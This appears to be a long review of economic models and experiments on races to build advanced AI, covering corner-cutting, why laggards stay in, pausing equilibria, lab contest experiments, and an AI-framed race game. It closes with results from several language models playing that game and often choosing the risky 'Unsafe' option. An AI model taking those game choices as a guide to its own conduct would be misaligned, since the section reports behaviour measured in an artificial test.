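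Public information can be safer than private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. With an enmity of 1 and µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

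In this model, the slightest advantage wins for certain, as in an all-pay auction. Emery, Park and Trager let luck affect the outcome of a race between two firms or states in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022 draft; journal version 2024). They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn that they are close. They found that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, public information is often safer than private information.

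Neither player can leave the race, so competing less here means spending more on safety. Laggards still cut more corners than capable leaders, and they win more often when the race is less decisive, which adds risk. But players also gain less from cutting corners in such a race. If capabilities are public, this second effect outweighs the first unless the players are close in capability.

Emery and colleagues model a race in which the loser's system can also cause a disaster. The more the overall risk depends on the loser, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is partly because the loser is usually the less capable player, who takes fewer safety precautions, and partly because each player has a reason to rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

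Other researchers they cite model the race over time. In a 2019 contest model by Bimpikis and colleagues, players who know they are behind exert less effort than players who are behind without knowing it, and a player who learns they are far behind may give up on the prize. Stafford and colleagues found in 2021 that a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. So a large lead is safe in the Armstrong model but not in every race.

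### Why firms stay in a race they would rather not run

Whether a firm quits depends on what happens to it afterwards. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, and the first AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

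They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an interview that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In a hypothetical race, ten equally strong firms compete to build AGI for a prize of 100. The race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 900, including any that had quit. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so all ten firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm expects −180 if it quits and −172 if it stays in, because staying in gives it a one-in-ten chance of the prize if the race ends safely.

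Two things could make a firm leave this race:

- **Its exit makes the race safer.** The firm quits if leaving lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.9 percentage points.
- **Staying in costs money.** The firm quits if it has to pay more than 8 to continue.

A firm so far behind that it has a 1% chance of winning gains only 0.8 by staying in the race. It would quit if staying in cost 1, or if quitting lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

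*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) rules out the first of these possibilities. It presents the race for AGI as one in which the winner dominates the loser completely and the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both sides doesn't affect either side's decision. That risk is irrelevant to a player's decision only if the player's own choice doesn't change it. In the example, a firm whose exit would lower the risk by one percentage point should quit.

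Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found another way that shared danger can remove discouragement. His players compete through an unsafe activity that harms all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. All players choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize less than others. In an ordinary lottery contest, the player who values the prize less competes less hard. If the danger depends only on the highest level of activity, a player below that level faces the same danger with less chance of the prize, and can match its rivals without adding to the risk.

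Polborn also found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further players make the race less reckless. A year later, he reached the opposite result with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, using a model in which firms give up safety work to move faster. The effect of more competitors therefore depends on how speed creates danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three equal AI companies, in which a company that speeds up endangers the future profits of all three but considers only its own. In the main scenario, the companies put half of their computing power into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each company also considered the damage its research could do to the others, it would put about 3% into research, and the chance would fall to 33%. If being faster no longer helped a company win the prize,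 the chance would fall to 12%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In this scenario, a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, and each rival wins about 22% of the time. Gan doesn't count the customer revenue that a company gives up when it uses its computers for research. The only downside counted for a laggard that does research is therefore the added danger, so being a year behind doesn't give it a reason to drop out.

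### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms would slow down without government intervention. Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Until that happens, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

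The model has two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may race for a while and then pause until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, they wait for it to catch up and then advance together at its speed. A leader that pauses gives up its lead, so it pauses only if the threshold is not too far behind. Otherwise it races forever.

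If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, the threshold moves at half of full speed and the leader is slightly ahead of its rival. The leader slows down if the follower will join in pacing after it catches up. If the follower will keep racing regardless, slowing down is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than racing, so it races.

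The follower is never discouraged in either pattern because, unlike in the 1983 patent race, research has no direct cost and a firm in second place earns more whenever its own capability improves. The follower also adds no risk while it is behind, because risk depends only on the more capable firm. It has a strategic reason to hurry as well, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

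Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide a new model until release can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. When danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the model stays hidden for a short time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten that time. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, ignorance makes the race safer. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what their rivals do, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once.

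Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that can stop developing a technology but never restart. Both advance at the same speed, so neither falls behind until one stops. Developing the technology creates the risk, and a firm that has stopped goes on earning from what it has built. If its rival has stopped, a firm should stop when the danger of continuing exceeds the growth in profit. For example, if another month of development would raise all future profits by 2%, the firm should continue if the chance of disaster is 1% and stop if it is 3%.

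When the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both eventually stop, although they may go further than a monopolist would. When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. A firm that leaves this race does so because the technology has become too dangerous, not because it is losing.

### Two states that can race or pause

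Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, modelled two states competing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. They call the states the Frontrunner and the Laggard. If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead, σ measures technological uncertainty, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 0.3 gives a 95% chance.

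In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses for maximum safety. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ = 0.1. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe subtracts *C* from each state's payoff.

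If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, their formulas give the value of *C* above which each state prefers to pause:

| Lead | Frontrunner, if the Laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if the Laggard races | Laggard, if the Frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if the Frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | always pauses | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
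| 0.3 | always pauses | always pauses | 3.9 | 17.8 |

As the lead grows, the Frontrunner becomes more willing to pause and the Laggard less willing. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2). If the states are almost level, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. With leads between about 0.03 and 0.17, both race. With a larger lead, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. At a lead of 0.2, racing raises the Laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

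Falling further behind doesn't deter the Laggard from racing, because the only downside is the risk of causing a catastrophe, which it runs only if it wins. As the lead grows, the gain and the risk from racing shrink together. However, if the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard also pauses at any gap when *C* is more than about 4.2. If the Frontrunner races, *C* may have to be almost 19 before the Laggard pauses, because pausing then gives up most of its chance of winning without protecting it from an accident by the Frontrunner.

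### What would make an AI laggard give up

The models differ in what a lead does and in whether a laggard can leave:

| Model | Players | What a lead does | Can the laggard quit? | Who suffers an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Two or more teams | Makes the leader safer, if capabilities are public | No | Everyone |
| Emery and colleagues | Two firms or states | If large and public, makes both sides more careful | No | Everyone |
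| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms that divide resources between speed and safety | Not studied: the results concern the number of firms | Quitting would not protect it | Everyone |
| Gan | Three equal companies in the main scenario | Raises the odds of winning 2.5 times per year of lead | No | Every company |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Two firms | Can make the leader pause | It can pause, but prefers to race | Both firms |
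| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Two firms that start level | Appears only after one firm stops | Yes, and it keeps its earnings | Both firms |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard readier to race | It can pause but not leave | Both states |

No player in these models leaves because it is behind, mostly because the models assume that a laggard can stay in the race at no cost. Building advanced AI is expensive, so a model with running costs could give a different result.

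In the race between states, a small cost of racing could stop the Laggard, but only if it was far behind. With *C* = 2 and σ = 0.1, the Laggard's gain from racing instead of pausing is about 9% of the value of a safe win at a lead of 0.2, 1% at a lead of 0.5 and 0.1% at a lead of 0.7. If racing cost 2% of that value more than pausing, the Laggard would race only at leads below about 0.42.

Rewards for second place can either encourage or discourage the laggard's effort, depending on whether it has to work for them. In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, the follower keeps working because its profit depends on its own capability. Bova and colleagues propose donations from the winner, which benefit the laggard whether or not it works and so give it less reason to overtake.

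Even profits of the first kind might not keep a distant follower investing if research were costly. If the leader's capability is 2, the values in Fudenberg and Koh's examples imply that a follower level with it earns 7.4, one that is one unit behind earns 1, and one that is two units behind earns 0.14. The same small improvement raises each follower's profit by the same percentage, so the most distant follower gains about a fiftieth as much as the level one. If the improvement cost each follower the same amount, the most distant one would have the least reason to pay for it.

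A laggard is therefore likely to quit when staying in is costly and second place pays little, as in the 1983 patent-race models. The risk of a shared catastrophe makes quitting less likely, because quitting does not protect a laggard from its rival's accident, and a laggard that stays in ignores the harm its own accident would do to others. The corner-cutting firm in the earlier example likewise kept competing at much larger gaps when other people bore the harm from its accidents.

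Whether the race becomes safer when a distant laggard quits depends on which projects can cause accidents. In the pacing model, a follower behind the frontier adds no danger, so its exit would not directly lower the risk. In the race between states, the Laggard's carelessness matters only if it wins, which becomes rare as the gap grows. But if a system that loses the race can still cause a disaster, as in the model of Emery and colleagues, a careless project adds danger however far behind it is.

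## Laboratory experiments on contests and races

In the models so far, a player stops spending when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. To test whether people behave this way, economists pay them to play contests in a laboratory.

A typical experiment seats about twenty students at separate computers and gives each one points that they can later exchange for money. In each of twenty or thirty rounds, the computer pairs each student with an anonymous opponent, usually a new one. Both decide how many points to spend trying to win a prize, and they keep whatever they don't spend. The experimenters pay out a few rounds chosen at random.

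When students compete in a laboratory by spending points, economists can observe effort directly, as they can't in real competitions. They can also make the players equal, so that the one who falls behind isn't simply the worse player. The drawback is that students only choose a number on a screen instead of doing a real task. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) chose this design on purpose in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, because real tasks cause fatigue and boredom, which the theory ignores.

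Mago and her co-authors let equal players get ahead in a race to two wins. March and Sahm gave one player more ability than the other. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, let players build up their own head starts. The set-ups were:

| Experiment | Subjects | Contest | Prize | Contests per subject | Contests paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and Sahm | 192 students in Munich | One-stage lottery | €2, later €10 | 30 | 3 |
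| Mago and colleagues | 108 students in California | Race to two wins with lottery stages | $4, plus $1 per stage won in some versions | 20 | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | 180 students in Abu Dhabi | All-pay auction with two rounds of bidding | 20 dirhams (about $5) | 25, including 5 for practice | 1 |

### Why people spend too much

Mago and colleagues note that people in contest experiments almost always spend more than the equilibrium amount. In the version of their race without stage prizes, the predicted average was 32 francs (the experiment's currency) per player per race, but players spent 61. Two players together spent about 122 francs on a prize worth 100. Spending fell with practice but was well above the prediction even in the last five races.

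The excess was smaller in the other two experiments. Equally matched players in March and Sahm's lottery spent 21% more than predicted when the prize was €2 and 4% more when it was €10. In the auction of Goel and colleagues, the two players' total spending was predicted to equal the prize on average, but exceeded it by 7% to 9%.

Mago and colleagues list several explanations from earlier research:

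- People make mistakes. In the first stage of their race the equilibrium bid was about 16, and subjects could bid anything up to 100, so a mistake could be much larger upward than downward.
- People want to beat their opponent, not just to make money. In a one-stage lottery contest, two players who care only about doing better than each other spend twice the equilibrium amount.
- People overestimate small chances of winning.
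- People enjoy winning, whatever the prize is worth.

The last two would be especially likely to keep a laggard competing, since a laggard has only a small chance of winning and may have little money to gain.

### An opponent who is twice as able

In half of March and Sahm's sessions, one player in each pair got two lottery tickets for every point and the other got one. Players swapped roles halfway through the rounds for each prize. In equilibrium, both should spend 11% less than they would in an equal contest. With the €10 prize, which was 1,000 points, the average spending in the later rounds was:

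| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 250 | 260 |
| Stronger player | 222 | 259 |
| Weaker player | 222 | 191 |

In March and Sahm's experiment, the weaker players cut their spending by 27%, and the stronger ones hardly changed theirs. With the €2 prize, the weaker players spent 10% less than equal players, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics such as age and attitude to risk.

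March and Sahm's experiment shows that weaker players get discouraged. With the large prize, they estimate that facing a stronger opponent lowered weaker players' spending by 69 points, with a standard error of 12, so the cut was almost certainly larger than the 28 points that theory predicts. For the stronger players, they estimate a fall of 1 point with a standard error of 22. This is compatible with no change, but also with the predicted fall of 28 points, so we can't tell whether stronger players relax.

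March and Sahm attribute the difference to disappointment aversion, the idea that people suffer when they get less than they expected. If the stronger player expects to win two times in three, she expects 667 of the 1,000 points on average, and losing leaves her 667 short. The weaker player expects 333, so losing disappoints him less and he has less reason to spend.

The explanation fits the direction of the results, but it matches their size only if players are overconfident. If equal players each expect to win half the time, and unequal players' estimates of their own chances add up to one, March and Sahm's formula implies that a player twice as able as her opponent spends at least 9% less than she would against an equal. She spends as much against the weaker player only if the two estimates add up to more than one. The experiment doesn't test this, because March and Sahm assumed that stronger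 players are more confident of winning and did not measure players' expectations.

The weaker players' spending also seemed to recover, from 155 points in the first three rounds with the large prize to 230 in the last three, but some of this may be because bolder people had taken over the role. March and Sahm had first given it to the more cautious half of each session, according to a test of attitudes to risk, and more cautious people spent less in the contest.

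Earlier experiments suggest that a larger gap discourages both players. March and Sahm cite one by Bettina Rockenbach and Marcin Waligora in which the stronger players did not cut their spending when they had a two-to-one advantage, but both players did at four to one. In another, by Miguel Fonseca, both players spent less at a ratio of about 2.3, though the prize was only 20 pence. March and Sahm also cite a survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, which found mixed evidence for the discouragement effect.

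### Falling behind in a race

Mago and colleagues tested three versions of a race in which the first player to win two lottery stages received 100 francs. The first version had no stage prizes and matched Klumpp and Polborn's three-state primary, in which the laggard should spend a third as much as the leader in the second stage. The second version added a prize of 25 francs for each stage won. The third kept the stage prizes and increased the role of luck, which made the predicted spending of leader and laggard equal.

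In the second stage, the players spent the following amounts:

| Version | Leader: predicted | Leader: observed | Laggard: predicted | Laggard: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage prizes | 14.1 | 28.5 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Stage prizes | 22.0 | 37.0 | 13.2 | 28.1 |
| Stage prizes and more luck | 7.5 | 24.4 | 7.5 | 23.3 |

The paper's text swaps the observed figures in the first two rows. But only the order in the table agrees with the paper's totals for each version and with its statement that both players raised their spending after the first stage. In either order, a laggard in the race without stage prizes spent at least five times the predicted amount.

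The leader still outspent the laggard in the versions where theory predicted it, so the subjects did respond to the score, but much less than predicted. Without stage prizes, the laggard won the second stage 39% of the time, against a predicted 25%.

Laggards lost money by persisting. A laggard that won the second stage reached a deciding stage in which it would win 100 francs half the time but spend about 32 on average, so reaching that stage was worth about 18 francs. Laggards spent 23.5 francs for a 39% chance of reaching it, and so lost about 17 francs on average. Against a leader who spends 28.5 francs, a laggard's first franc adds only about 0.6 francs to its expected winnings. Judging by these averages, a laggard would have done best to quit, although in theory it should always spend something. Because everyone overspent in the deciding stage, reaching it was worth less, which should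 have made laggards quit sooner.

Mago and colleagues also tested whether losing a stage is disheartening in itself. If it is, the loser of the first stage should have spent less than the winner in the second, even in the version where both had the same incentive. The difference was about one franc and was not statistically significant. The loser of the second stage also did not spend significantly less in the third, where the players were level again.

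Results may differ when subjects perform a real task instead of choosing a number to represent their effort. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used such a task in the same best-of-three format and found that a win or a loss affected later performance apart from the incentives. A player who has just lost can still type in any number, but may find it harder to concentrate on a task.

### Longer races

Daniel Zizzo simulated a patent race to ten wins in an earlier experiment in 2002. His subjects had limited budgets, and Mago and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a subject who cut back was discouraged or saving money for later rounds.

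Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes to the set-up determine whether the firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. The subjects' strategies changed much less than predicted, and in most versions the race tended towards an entrenched leader. So people who fight back in a race to two wins may still settle into second place when the race has no fixed end.

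### Head starts and money already spent

Goel and colleagues gave each player 40 dirhams to bid for a prize of 20. The players bid twice, and the one with the higher total won, but both paid everything they had bid. After the first bids, the players learned their opponent's exact bid, whether it had reached 5 or 10 dirhams, or only which of them was ahead.

Suppose one player bids 8 dirhams in the first round and the other bids 3, giving the leader a head start of 5. The first 3 dirhams of each player's bid cancel out. That money is gone whatever happens next, so a rational player ignores it as a sunk cost. As in the one-shot auction with a head start, each player should bid nothing more with a probability equal to the head start divided by the prize, which here is 5/20, or 25%.

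For the rounds in which players saw the exact bids, their estimates imply these chances of bidding nothing in the second round:

| Head start (dirhams) | Predicted, both players | Laggard who had bid nothing | Laggard who had bid 5 | Leader whose rival had bid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 32% | 15% |
| 15 | 75% | 55% | 38% | 23% |

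Laggards dropped out more often as the gap grew, but the increase was less steep than predicted. Laggards who had bid nothing in the first round dropped out more often than predicted at small gaps and less often at large ones. Those who had bid 5 dirhams dropped out less often than predicted at every gap in the table.

Laggards' average second bid followed a similar pattern, rising slightly until the head start reached about 4 dirhams and then falling. This is close to the prediction that a small head start should hardly affect the laggard in an all-pay auction. Laggards who had bid nothing and were 10 dirhams behind bid about 7.8 on average, compared with a predicted 7.5.

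The leaders' bids were much further from the theory's predictions. The theory predicted that a leader with a head start of 10 over a rival who had bid nothing would add 2.5 dirhams on average, but leaders added about 8. Leaders barely eased off, even though their rivals could see how far behind they were.

The estimates also suggest that laggards spent more because of what they had already spent. For the same gap, a laggard who had bid 5 dirhams in the first round bid about 2.6 more in the second than one who had bid nothing. Past spending had no significant effect on leaders' second bids. However, people's total bids exceeded the value of the prize only about as often as the theory predicted for players who had both spent money early.

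The pattern may have another cause. Players chose their own first bids, so those who bid 5 may have been keener to win than those who bid nothing, and keener players would also bid more in the second round. Goel and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations with an experiment that assigns the first bids. The gap and past spending together account for only about 7% of the variation in whether laggards dropped out, and 2% of the variation in how much they bid.

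Total spending did not differ significantly between players who knew the exact gap and those who knew only who was ahead.

### What small stakes and short games can show

Overspending and sunk costs both suggest that people quit later than the models predict. The evidence is strongest for equal players who fall behind in a short race, as in Mago and colleagues' experiment. It is weaker for the auction, where some players who were behind quit sooner than predicted. But in March and Sahm's contest, the weaker players spent less than predicted when the prize was large. People may fight back after an unlucky loss to an equal opponent but become discouraged against a stronger one, though these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

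The stakes were also too small to deter anyone from competing when behind. The laggard who stayed in Mago and colleagues' race lost 17 francs, or about 66 cents. The experimenters paid out only two races in twenty, so the expected cost was about 7 cents. Someone who enjoys winning, or just wants something to do, might gladly pay that. A firm's directors face a different choice when the next stage costs millions.

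March and Sahm's results suggest that larger stakes bring people's spending closer to the models' predictions in some respects. When the prize rose from €2 to €10, still a small sum, evenly matched players' overspending fell from 21% to 4%, and weaker players went from spending 22% more than predicted to spending 14% less. But the larger prize always came after twenty rounds with the smaller one, so experience may have caused some of the change.

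Laboratory contests also leave out much of what makes a real laggard quit:

- **Running out of money.** Subjects had endowments larger than they needed. A company that is behind may have to persuade investors to pay for another year, and the investors may refuse while its managers still want to continue.
- **The cost of staying in.** A subject could stay in a contest by spending a single point. A patent race or an AI project has salaries and equipment to pay for whether or not it makes progress.
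- **Time.** A subject who lost started level with a new opponent a few minutes later. A research firm that drops out may lose its staff and find it hard to return.
- **Organisations.** The subjects decided alone. In a firm, a manager who started a project may want to keep it going, while someone else has the power to close it.

The first two would make a real competitor quit sooner than a student in a laboratory. A firm's attachment to a project it has already spent a lot on could have the opposite effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to being behind than of how large a gap would make a firm leave.

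In all three main experiments, a player who falls behind can stop spending but cannot switch to a riskier method. Laggards who still want to win can only spend more, so some laggards who seem stubborn might have gambled if the rules had allowed it.

A suitable experiment would charge players for every round they stay in, show them the gap between them, and let them choose between steady progress, a riskier method and quitting. It could test Liu's prediction that a follower gambles until the gap is too large and then quits. It could also test whether followers take more risk when a failed gamble takes money from the other player.

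## Experiments framed as an AI race

In the laboratory contests described so far, a player who fell behind could only spend more or spend less. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave players a faster but riskier way to work and told each to act for a company in a technological race against another company. The game adapts a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and three colleagues, in which companies that follow safety procedures pay a cost and develop more slowly than those that ignore them.

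### Safe and Unsafe steps

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival does:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so players don't know in advance which round will be the last. When the race ends, the player with the most steps gets 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

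Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine loses everything 40% of the time. Different groups of players faced a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these expected earnings per player, next to what people actually did:

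| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | Observed share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair of careful players would have earned far more than a pair of careless ones, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

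### Two failed predictions and one strong pattern

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onward. Before collecting data, they registered predictions that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

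The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing that people's behaviour differed from their original model. Players chose Unsafe more often in this version. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

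Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory. The strongest was that people copied their rivals. Their fullest regression implies that if a player who has just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe 50% of the time when the rival has also just chosen Safe, that player would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time when the rival has just chosen Unsafe.

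### Did falling behind make players less careful?

The paper's title attributes unsafe play to falling behind, but the support for this is weaker. In the fullest regression, the effect of the gap between the players depends on what each of them did in the previous round. The table shows the estimated chance that a player chooses Unsafe, assuming in every row that it would be 50% if the players were level:

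| Previous round | Player one step behind | Player one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 46% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Trailing players were noticeably less careful only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The coefficient for this effect is −0.296 per step of lead, which is just significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.048). If the regression omits the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). After the player's own Unsafe choice, the coefficient rises by 0.466 (*p* = 0.011), which more than cancels the effect. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so both chose Safe in only a minority of rounds.

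A simpler regression, which assumes that the gap has the same effect in all situations, gives a coefficient of +0.106, meaning that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. This result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Part of the difficulty is that the gap depends on past behaviour. Both players have always made the same number of moves, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. Winners must therefore have played Unsafe more often than losers. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later gave the game to language models, calculated a difference of 16 percentage points from the human data.

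If some people are bolder than others, the bold ones get ahead and keep choosing Unsafe. This makes leaders look careless and could hide a real tendency of laggards to take risks. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this bias, but a single choice is a rough measure of boldness.

Also, a player loses ground only by choosing Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe. In that situation, the regression's estimated effect is large for the rival's move and almost zero for the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's Unsafe choice than that they respond to being behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that neither pattern shows cause and effect.

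### How far behind anyone got

A player can fall at most half a step further behind in each round, so the largest possible gap is 2.5 steps after five rounds and about 4.8 steps after 9.6 rounds, the average length of a race. Fernández Domingos and Han don't report the gaps, but the difference of 16 percentage points in Unsafe choices implies that a typical loser was much closer to the winner. Over 9.6 rounds, it amounts to about one and a half extra Unsafe choices by the winner, or three-quarters of a step in a race of roughly twelve steps.

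A player facing the largest gap, 2.5 steps at the start of the sixth round, could still overtake the leader if the player chose Unsafe and the leader chose Safe from then on. The player would draw level after five more rounds and be ahead after six, and the race lasts that long about a third of the time. If the leader also keeps choosing Unsafe, the gap never closes.

The experiment mostly describes people who are slightly behind in a race they could still win, whereas in many of the models the competitors who give up are far behind.

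### Why nobody could give up

Players had no way to leave the race. The instructions warned that anyone who ran out of time on a decision would count as having abandoned the experiment and would not be paid, which meant losing the £2 participation fee and any winnings. Five people ran out of time during a race.

Players also had no financial reason to leave, because staying in cost nothing and every round paid something. A player certain to lose would earn 1.4 points more per round by choosing Unsafe, with no danger of a setback. When the maximum risk was 60%, a player certain to win could expect to earn more by choosing Safe. In a nine-round race, one more Unsafe choice would add 1.4 points in round pay but cost the winner about 7 points in expected losses from a setback.

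A laggard who had given up on the prize would therefore make the same choice as one desperate to win it. The discouragement effect could not show up as quitting and could easily look like gambling. Gambling also had unusually little downside, because the laggard's extra risk mattered only if the gamble succeeded.

When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties for first place and expects to earn about 7 points over nine rounds. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns 16.6. In most models of AI races, falling behind gives no such protection, because the winner's accident harms everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han list the absence of harm to others among the study's limitations.

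They also built a model in which simulated players copy successful strategies from one another, and it reproduces the general pattern of their results. But the model fits best when players copy almost at random, adopting a strategy that earns 10 points more only 52.5% of the time. Pham and colleagues report that if players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest.

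### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models play against copies of themselves. Each model played 30 two-player races, which gave 60 sequences of choices to compare with 340 from humans. Five of the seven were small, cheap versions of their developers' models. The models received the rules, the state of the race and the previous round's choices as text.

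Pham and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each population's decisions, to see which information best predicted the next choice. The last two columns of the table show how much of the prediction came from the gap and from the rival's previous move:

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
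| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

Most of the models varied little in how they played, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences by similarity and found eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, but every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three, all mostly Safe. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the common patterns.

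Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme policy. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, while people hardly distinguished between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. Both copies of the model behaved the same way, so one rarely fell behind the other and the gap between them could not predict their choices. The model's apparent response to its rival's last move is also misleading, because that move mainly reflected the level of risk.

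Pham and colleagues looked at trailing more directly in races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. Without any instruction about the company's character, the shares of Unsafe choices were:

| Model | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 85% | 87% |

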